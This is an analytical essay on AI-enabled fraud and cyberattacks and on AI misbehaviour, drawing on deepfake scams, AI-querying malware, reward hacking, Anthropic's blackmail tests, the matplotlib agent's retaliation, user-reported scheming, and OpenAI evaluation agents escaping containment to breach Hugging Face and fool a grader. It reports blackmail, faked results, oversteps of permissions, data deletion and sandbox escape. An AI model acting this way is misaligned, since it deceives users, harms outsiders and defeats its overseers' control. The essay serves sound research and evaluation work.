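By the mid-2010s computer scientists had most of what they needed to make convincing fakes. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. In 2016 a system called Face2Face let an actor's expressions control another person's face in a video in real time. That year the AI company DeepMind presented WaveNet, which produced more natural speech than earlier systems. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington matched Barack Obama's mouth in a video to recordings of his voice. They trained their system on many hours of footage, an amount that exists for few private individuals.

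Public tools followed in late 2017. An anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Within a few months, somebody had packaged the method as FakeApp, a free program that required no coding. Most early victims were women depicted in fake pornography. Such videos harm the women even when every viewer knows they are fake, so crude tools were good enough. Fraud is harder because the fraudster must convince a particular person who may be suspicious.

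In 2019 an insurer said criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British energy company to send them €220,000. Nobody published a recording, so outsiders could not check whether the voice was synthetic. The evidence is firmer for a much larger loss in early 2024 at Arup, a British engineering company. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. But he joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million. The Hong Kong police described the case in February, and in May Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

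The police thought the criminals had prepared the videos in advance, so they may not have needed fakes that could answer questions. The fraud succeeded because the employee treated a familiar face and voice as proof of identity. Calling the finance chief back on a known number would probably have stopped it, however good the fake was. The research was about eight years old by then, but the company's procedures were still vulnerable to this kind of fraud.

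The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. These figures include scams that used AI-generated social media profiles and identity documents, as well as fake faces and voices. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 7% of the $8.6 billion in reported losses from all investment scams.

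The FBI said its AI figures might be too low. A victim who never suspects that a voice was synthetic has no reason to mention AI, though some people may also blame AI for fraud by a human impersonator. The totals are therefore good evidence that AI fraud has become common, but they don't measure its size precisely. A single year of data also can't show how fast it is growing.

### From a contest between machines to a simulated company

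In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, a hacking contest in which seven computer systems competed without human players. The systems searched unfamiliar programs for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company, won the $2 million first prize with its system, Mayhem.

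The organisers had created a small operating system for the contest so that attacks developed there would not work on ordinary computers. This was sensible containment, but it also made the result weaker evidence about ordinary software, which is far more complicated. Mayhem later played against human teams and finished last. No published evidence appears to link the contest to later crimes. Criminals could not download a cheap version of Mayhem that worked on real targets, and they could already trick employees into revealing passwords.

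Ten years later, researchers were testing language models, which can write code and commands. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May that a newer version had done so in 6 of 10.

A long chain of steps magnifies small differences in skill. Suppose that every step has the same independent chance s of success. The chance of completing all 32 is then

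P = s³².

A model that finishes the task 30% of the time would need a success rate of about 96.3% on each step, and one that finishes 60% of the time would need about 98.4%. These figures only illustrate how a gain of two percentage points per step can double the final score, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often try again.

Ten attempts per version is also a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version was probably better, but these scores don't show by how much.

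AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there did not prove that the model could take over a well-protected company. But an attacker can choose badly protected companies and does not need to succeed every time. Someone who attacks ten organisations with a 30% chance of success at each can expect about three successes.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

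Attackers had started using AI agents before any model completed AISI's simulation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected an espionage campaign in mid-September, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. It told the model that this was authorised security work. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, while people made a handful of important decisions.

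Other security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would have let other companies look for the same attackers, and it did not explain how it had calculated the 80% to 90% figure. It also corrected its statement about the speed of the attack. It had first reported thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Critics noted that a company selling AI had an interest in making its product sound powerful. The Chinese government denied involvement.

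Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which made full automation harder. The campaign very probably took place, because Anthropic could examine its customers' requests and had little to gain from inventing a misuse of its product. The AI's share of the work is still one company's estimate. Even an accurate count of steps would be a poor measure of how much skill the people had contributed, because choosing a target and judging the results may each be a single step.

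If Anthropic's account is broadly right, a state group found an AI agent useful about seven months before AISI reported that a model had completed AISI's simulation alone. The attackers could make the difficult decisions themselves, so they did not need a fully autonomous model. Evaluators who test only for complete autonomy can therefore be late to recognise the risk of attacks by people and AI working together.

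### Ransomware 3.0 and malware that queries a model

In June 2025 APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware against Ukraine that got commands from a language model while it ran. Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported the malware in July and called it LAMEHUG, while Google tracks it as PROMPTSTEAL. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as the first malware of this type that Google had observed in a live operation. The malware posed as an image generator while it collected documents and sent them to the attackers. The attackers used an open-weight model through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, probably with stolen access keys.

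The NYU paper on Ransomware 3.0 came out in August. Raz and colleagues tested whether a model could carry out every stage of an attack, how well it chose valuable files, and what traces it left for defenders to detect. They ran the program in settings that represented personal computers, company servers and industrial controllers. They chose open-weight models partly because commercial providers block such requests and can suspend the account, though the open-weight models also refused a few of the tasks.

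ESET, which had found the program on VirusTotal, named it PromptLock and noted that the function for destroying data seemed to be unfinished. The label "first known AI-powered ransomware" fit into headlines more easily than the company's caveats. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned where the program came from two days after its announcement, but ESET dated its correction 3 September, about a week after the announcement.

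In its correction, ESET still called PromptLock the first AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible if "ransomware" describes what a program can do, but misleading if readers take it to mean that criminals had used it. In November Google still listed PromptLock among the AI malware it had detected that year, although it labelled the program experimental and a proof of concept. A defender who counted the programs on such lists without checking whether each had been used by criminals would have overestimated the number of real attacks.

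The NYU prototype and the Russian malware were most likely developed independently, both as a result of the wide availability of models that write code. The NYU study cannot have been the source of the malware, because APT28 was using its program two months before the paper appeared. The malware could have influenced the NYU team, which must have finished the version in ESET's samples after Ukraine's report in July, because that version used a model that OpenAI had published only on 5 August. But the two programs had different purposes, and a few weeks would have been very little time to design, build and test the whole prototype.

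In early June 2025, Google identified an unfinished program called PROMPTFLUX. Its author, whom Google could not identify but thought might be a criminal, wanted Google's Gemini model to keep rewriting the program so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google found that the program could not yet break into a device. Within about three months, a Russian state group, a university team and PROMPTFLUX's author had all built programs that queried a language model.

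The basic idea was older than all three. Raz and colleagues mention BlackMamba, a prototype program that used a model to write keystroke-recording code as it ran. The security company HYAS published it in March 2023, 27 months before APT28's operation. APT28 could have learned the idea from BlackMamba, although nobody has documented a link. The lag for malware that queries a model is more than two years if we count from BlackMamba, but negative if we count from the NYU paper.

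### From experiments to shared tools

For some months after that, Google mostly found attackers experimenting. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported no "breakthrough capabilities" among state hacking groups. It described HONESTCUE, a new malware family that used Gemini to generate part of its code, as probably the work of one person or a small group with limited skill, who were still testing it.

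The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a more serious case, in which criminals planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The flaw let anyone with a valid password bypass the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, partly because their code contained an invented severity score. Google warned the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

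By September, Google had investigated a campaign in which an attacker stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. The attacker used AI agents to plan, build and run the campaign in less than six hours. The agents corrected faults and managed the search for vulnerable systems by themselves. Google had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system from start to finish, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

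Ten weeks later Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence came from a server its operator had left exposed, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). The system on that server compared versions of web applications from before and after a patch was announced, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. Intruders also exploited published patches in 1988, but they had to do this work themselves.

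The server also held data stolen from victims and more conventional attack scripts, so it is unclear how much the AI had achieved alone. A note in one of the server's files described the project as a pilot. Google found the server because its operator was careless, and a more careful group could have reached the same point earlier. Google's "firsts" are the first cases that Google saw, and it can monitor misuse of Gemini more easily than misuse of open-weight models running on an attacker's own computers.

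The clearest transfer of 2026 involved ARTEX, a free tool for defenders that coordinates AI agents for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers had been using it since at least August, about a month after its publication. The lag was short because ARTEX could connect to existing models and required little technical skill. It was also good at finding systems, such as supplier portals, that organisations protect less carefully than their main applications.

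In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that in some intrusions attackers took under three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. Attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another campaign involved more than 2,250 organisations that used a cloud backup service. That number refers to attempted sign-ins, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), although Infosecurity Magazine described it as access to the organisations' systems.

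ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic, which gives defenders a chance to detect it. But an alarm helps only if somebody responds in time, and three hours may be too short for a company whose security staff have gone home. AISI's simulation had no defenders, which is closer to reality for such a company than for a bank with staff on duty all night.

The FBI found that the attackers relied mainly on DeepSeek's Flash models. These were not the most capable models available, but they were cheap, capable enough, and showed no noticeable safeguards when users described an attack as a penetration test. Keeping the strongest models from the public would therefore have done little to stop these attacks. The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, saying that it was only for authorised testing. Copies and a paid version remained available, and in early November researchers found more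 than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, some of which may have belonged to legitimate testers.

Older methods were still far more common in the first half of 2026. *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), a survey by the security company Recorded Future, found that most attackers who used AI added it to familiar techniques instead of replacing them. The survey period ended just before ARTEX appeared, so it doesn't show how much changed afterwards. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, but one month may be unusual and the count does not show how many involved AI. Defenders were also wasting time on AI-written exploits that did not work.

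Amazon's decoy computers recorded activity in October and early November that the company believed, with moderate confidence, came from ARTEX agents. The agents were searching for access keys to commercial AI models, and the attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches. Amazon could not confirm the agents' reports of what they had achieved elsewhere.

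## AI misbehaviour first seen in staged tests, then in products

Criminals and spies use AI models to do harm, but the models also do things that neither their users nor developers want, such as reporting that an unfinished job is done. Researchers first saw much of this misbehaviour in games, benchmarks and invented office scenarios, and people have since seen similar behaviour in products.

Misbehaviour seen in a staged test can later appear in a product without anything escaping from the test, because the tested model and the product usually share the training that produced it. Even perfect containment of the test therefore does not protect customers.

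A simplified picture of training shows how such a habit can form. Developers have a model attempt a task many times, score the attempts automatically, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose that honest work succeeds with probability a, and that the grader accepts a faked result with probability d. If both earn the same reward and a failed fake costs nothing extra, training favours faking whenever

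d > a.

Faking a result earns a model the most reward on tasks that are too hard for it or that the grader cannot check properly. Customers bring both kinds of task. The behaviour may still not appear in the product, which has its own instructions and safeguards and has often been trained further.

### Reward hacking, from a boat race to ChatGPT

In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game. It learned that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race, as Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* recounts. A hobbyist rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for touching its bumpers, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. In cases like these, developers could see what had gone wrong and change the scoring.

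With language models, the problem spread to commercial work. The Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its system had made some programs run 100 times faster, but the company had trusted its own measurement code, which contained a bug that the system had exploited. In an experiment, researchers told models to beat a stronger chess program, and the models tampered with the opponent to make it lose.

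Trying to train a model not to cheat can make its cheating harder to detect. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Transformer reports that when OpenAI penalised a model for stating in this reasoning that it intended to cheat, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to.

By early 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had judged more than 100 solutions from coding agents to be cheating, according to its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The solutions came from tests of ability, in which nobody was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

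The best-measured case in a product is "calculator hacking", which OpenAI found in ChatGPT after it released GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic but behaved as though it had searched for information. The later GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. The harm to any one user is probably slight, but users may trust an answer more if they think it rests on a search.

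Calculator hacking appeared about nine years after the boat race, and nobody had demonstrated that particular trick beforehand. The general warning still applied, but OpenAI could not tell from it which form the behaviour would take.

### Blackmail in an invented office

In its best-known staged test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's description of the set-up, which the company published in 2025 with its Claude 4 models.

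In June 2025 Anthropic extended the work to 16 models from several companies. In simulations, the researchers gave the models harmless business goals, then threatened to replace them or gave them instructions that conflicted with those goals, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*. Nolan reported blackmail rates of up to 96% (*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, 2025).

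That figure is easy to misuse. The chance that a model blackmails somebody in ordinary use is

P(blackmail) = P(situation) × P(blackmail, given the situation),

where the situation includes a goal under threat, a compromising secret, and a way to use it. Anthropic measured only the last term, for a situation that it had written itself. A rate of 96% is alarming if such situations are common and almost irrelevant if they never occur, and the experiment could not show which is true.

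Anthropic has since changed how it trains its models. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test greatly reduced the blackmail, but did not improve behaviour in a separate assessment that Anthropic had kept out of training. Broader material, such as stories about AI systems behaving admirably, improved behaviour more widely. *Teaching Claude why* also reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. This is real progress, but a perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence of good behaviour than a perfect score on a new test would be.

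### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts, which programmers download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make it faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the maintainers want a human involved in every contribution and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

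In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Matplotlib's maintainers later decided the change was not worth making anyway.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), includes the operator's statement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model tools and broad permissions, inside a sandbox with its own accounts. The sandbox protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent needed access to GitHub, the website where programmers share code, and a public blog to do what the operator wanted.

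The operator denied telling the agent to attack anyone or reading the post before it appeared. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, and in one, the operator told the agent to respond to comments without asking first. The agent's personality came from a text file, known as its soul document, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained no instruction to retaliate. The file did include instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but also not to be obnoxious or leak private information.

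The agent could edit the file containing those instructions, and the operator could not say when the line about not backing down first appeared, so a person may have written a combative character or the agent may have drifted into one. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no company had a full record and the public does not know which model wrote the post. Nobody has published logs of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub. The agent posted a copy of the file that matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could have supplied both.

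Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The agent had worked continuously for 59 hours and produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them, which is good evidence that a machine wrote the text but weaker evidence about who had the idea for the attack. His 75% also includes the possibility that the operator gave the agent a personality likely to pick fights. The agent more likely than not acted on its own, but the evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

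As in the blackmail test, the agent in the matplotlib affair used information about a person to press him to reverse a decision. But it acted in public, used no secret or private threat, and was in no danger itself. The affair came about eight months after the test, and it counts as the same behaviour if that is defined broadly, as an agent putting personal pressure on somebody who blocks its goal. It does not count under the narrower definition of a model blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced.

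### Scheming reported by users

One episode cannot show how common such behaviour is. The broadest attempt to collect others is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. The researchers searched the social network X for posts in which people shared screenshots of their exchanges with AI systems, or links to them.

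The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and combined the names of AI products with words suggesting deception, disobedience or shock. It returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap AI model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. The paper calls these posts "transcripts", but most are only candidates. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each one from 0 to 9.

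A post needed a score of 5 to count, which required clear evidence of behaviour that went against the user's intentions or was concealed. An innocent mistake also had to be a less likely explanation. The researchers told the scoring model to choose the lower score when unsure and to exclude jokes, advertisements and experiments. After merging duplicates, they counted 698 separate incidents in the 895 posts that passed.

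An incident could count as "scheming-related" through disobedience alone or concealment alone, whereas scheming requires both. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The matplotlib agent received the highest score, an 8, partly because its published instructions did not call for an attack. This assumes that the operator's file of instructions was genuine and complete.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their combined judgement at 0.77. Claude applied the rules about as consistently as a person would. This agreement does not show that the screenshots are authentic, and an expert who sees only a screenshot is missing the same context that Claude is.

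Many of the incidents look like behaviour that researchers had staged:

- A coding agent claimed to have fixed a fault and invented data to make the repair look real.
- OpenAI's Codex, restricted to reading files, noted the restriction in its reasoning and then wrote a file anyway.
- Claude Code wanted a video transcribed, and when Google's Gemini refused, it claimed that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments.
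- Grok spent months assuring a user that staff were reviewing his suggestions, through a system that did not exist.

Some incidents did serious damage. One agent deleted a live system holding two and a half years of student work, and another wiped a user's entire drive after a request to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that incompetence may explain the worst cases better than scheming does. They found no case of a model deliberately underperforming or faking good behaviour during training, both of which are hard to observe outside a test. Several models "admitted" a motive when users confronted them, but a model can give a plausible confession or excuse that isn't true.

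### What the fivefold rise can show

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More talk about scheming therefore does not explain the whole increase.

It does not follow that models became more inclined to misbehave. The number of incidents that reach such a count is roughly

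incidents = N × r × s,

where N is the number of tasks people give to AI systems, r is the share that go wrong in this way, and s is the share of those that somebody posts with good evidence. Suppose that the use of agents doubled in those months and s rose by a factor of 1.7. Then r would need to rise by only 4.9 ÷ (2 × 1.7), or about 1.4, to produce the whole increase. The true figures for N and s are unknown. Several companies released more capable agents during the period, and OpenClaw spread quickly. The matplotlib affair also fell in the final month and may have prompted people to post incidents that they would earlier have shrugged off.

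The posts are also self-selected, because the people who share such things on X are disproportionately programmers and AI enthusiasts. The sample therefore contains many coding agents and few hospital or school systems. Employees often cannot publish what happens at work, and users who are successfully deceived don't know there is anything to post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, and they are very probably right, since they searched only one website. Their study is good evidence that these behaviours occur in ordinary use, but poor evidence of how often they occur or whether the rate per task is growing.

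### METR's list

METR's list is much smaller and draws on better-informed sources. It contained 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR compiled it for a pilot assessment in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
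| METR's own tests of ability | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the most common objection to staged evidence does not apply. It believes most of the 24 published incidents happened in real use. It chose the cases from its own tests that seemed most interesting after a quick review, so the list is not a representative sample. Anthropic supplied nearly half of the incidents because it publishes more detail, so its share is weak evidence of whether its models behave worse than others.

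The list grades how far each agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to avoid detection. In 25 incidents the agent did both to some degree, and in five its deception might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught every incident. The method partly explains this finding, since an agent that erased its traces would be unlikely to appear on the list. METR accepts that worse incidents may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

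### The case against staged scenarios

Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise several good reasons to discount experiments like the blackmail test. The scenarios are often crude, and some seem written to push a model towards bad behaviour. A model may act as a villain because the story calls for one. Some experiments produce striking anecdotes but don't test a hypothesis. Most importantly, showing that a model can be led to scheme does not show that it tends to scheme.

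Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, illustrates the problem, which Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) openly acknowledge. They invented situations, ran models through them and kept refining those that produced interesting failures. In one situation, an agent in a simulated laboratory disagreed with an experiment on ethical grounds. In that role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, reported success, and confessed only when a simulated colleague asked exactly the right questions.

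Ten of the other eleven models never intervened secretly, but this does not show that they are safe, because zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 14% for any one model. Lynch and colleagues also tuned the scenario on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against using the results as a ranking, since a different scenario might have led a different model to intervene secretly.

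The objection is weaker when critics use it to claim that the behaviour exists only in contrived tests. ChatGPT has pretended to search the web without anyone writing a story to make it do so. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested to Transformer that some failures might be fixed simply by telling the model not to do anything dodgy. But the matplotlib agent attacked Shambaugh even though it apparently had a similar instruction.

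### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid contrived scenarios. They took ChatGPT conversations that users had held with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another AI model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then compared the forecast with real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

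The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. When the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13, about what would be expected by chance.

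Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91, but that overstates how well the method works. Some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next, so even a forecast that assumed no change would get a high correlation. When the researchers tested such a forecast, the simulation beat it in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. The simulation was more useful for large changes, where it did better in 8 of 11.

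The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real product, including how the tools behaved. When the researchers allowed for those differences, their largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. An audit by the same method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, so the simulation was better at finding the behaviour than at predicting its frequency.

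Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. Running an untested model on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The OpenAI team instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using copies of the original code and records of earlier sessions. A judge model was given pairs of sessions, one real and one imitated, and asked to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance. This is encouraging, but an agent might still misbehave in ways that depend on details the judge did not notice.

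The method cannot reliably catch rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about ten times in 100 million real conversations. Old conversations also cannot show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. And the graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing, as OpenAI's experiment with penalties suggests.

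Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly because the conversations are private. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions of which of two models would behave better were right 64% of the time. This is better than guessing, but not accurate enough to check a company's claims closely.

The results confirm the critics' point that prompts chosen to cause misbehaviour are a poor guide to how often it occurs. But the models also misbehaved at measurable rates in conversations that nobody had designed to provoke them. The results don't settle how seriously to take the blackmail scenario, because a situation that rare would hardly appear in the sample.

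### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods work less well on models that can detect when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this ability in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the model's reasoning for statements that its behaviour was being tested, and looked for reasoning about how a grader or overseer would respond.

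| Conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a behaviour test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

When asked, the model could identify conventional tests almost perfectly, often from obvious cues such as an exam-style question. It mentioned that it might be in a test much less often when it wasn't asked. Simulated deployment looked nearly the same as real use, which is probably its greatest advantage.

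A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well and so seem safer than it is, or it may treat the scenario as fiction, play its part and seem more dangerous than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sabotaged the simulated laboratory most often, also remarked most often that it might be in a test, doing so in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspicion caused the concealment. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

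Under the second possibility, a model that misbehaves only in tests could still harm real users, because models also mistake real use for a test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several such cases, including one in which Gemini decided that a genuine request was a test and planned its answer to impress the examiner. The 5.38% in the table suggests how often this could happen. If one conversation in 10,000 is a test, a model that always checked whether it was being tested would correctly flag that one and wrongly flag about 538 real ones. If it misbehaved only in the conversations it flagged, almost all of the misbehaviour would affect real users.

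In ordinary conversation, models rarely seem to reason about whether they are being tested, so the actual number is probably far lower. The risk may be higher for agents doing long technical tasks, because that work looks more like a benchmark. Even when a model correctly guesses that it is in a test, its actions may not be safe, because the test can have a working connection to the outside. In 2026, agents reached real organisations during evaluations.

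## AI safety tests that reached real organisations in 2026

Evaluators test how well a model can attack computers by telling it to attack some. They usually switch off the filters that would stop customers from using it this way, because the filters would hide what the model can do. Only the barrier around the test then protects everyone else. If that barrier fails or is missing, the model may attack outsiders' computers during the test, with no lag between demonstration and transfer. The model does not have to escape for this to happen, because it can send commands to those computers while still running on its developer's.

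AI safety tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI reached real organisations in 2026. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, Anthropic wrongly believed a barrier was in place, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

| Who ran the test | State of the barrier | First known action against outsiders | When the tester found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents got past it | 9 July | 20 July | 11 days |
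| Anthropic | Missing by mistake | April | 24 July | About three months |
| AISI | Left open on purpose | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

AISI ran the least restricted test and noticed the problem soonest. The delay depended on whether anyone was watching, and partly on luck.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

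Agents had already broken both restrictions during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent left a note for others in a shared internal service, which became an improvised message board, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. But when heavy agent activity crashed the service on 4 July, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew of, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had found new ways around the restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

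On 9 July an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Over the next four days agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting website, and ran code on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the same day that agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced it the next day in a statement it later updated (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials the agents had used when OpenAI asked it to.

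OpenAI told the public within a day of understanding what had happened, but this was eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently linked to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, and reported no effect on its other customers' material, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents did little harm given how much access they had, probably because they were looking for something very specific.

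### What METR found about motives and coordination

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

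Many of these agents had an impossible task, because nobody could exploit the flaw it specified. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. However, they concluded from the published paper about the benchmark that a grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

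OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The flags that the agents already had would have earned them a passing score.

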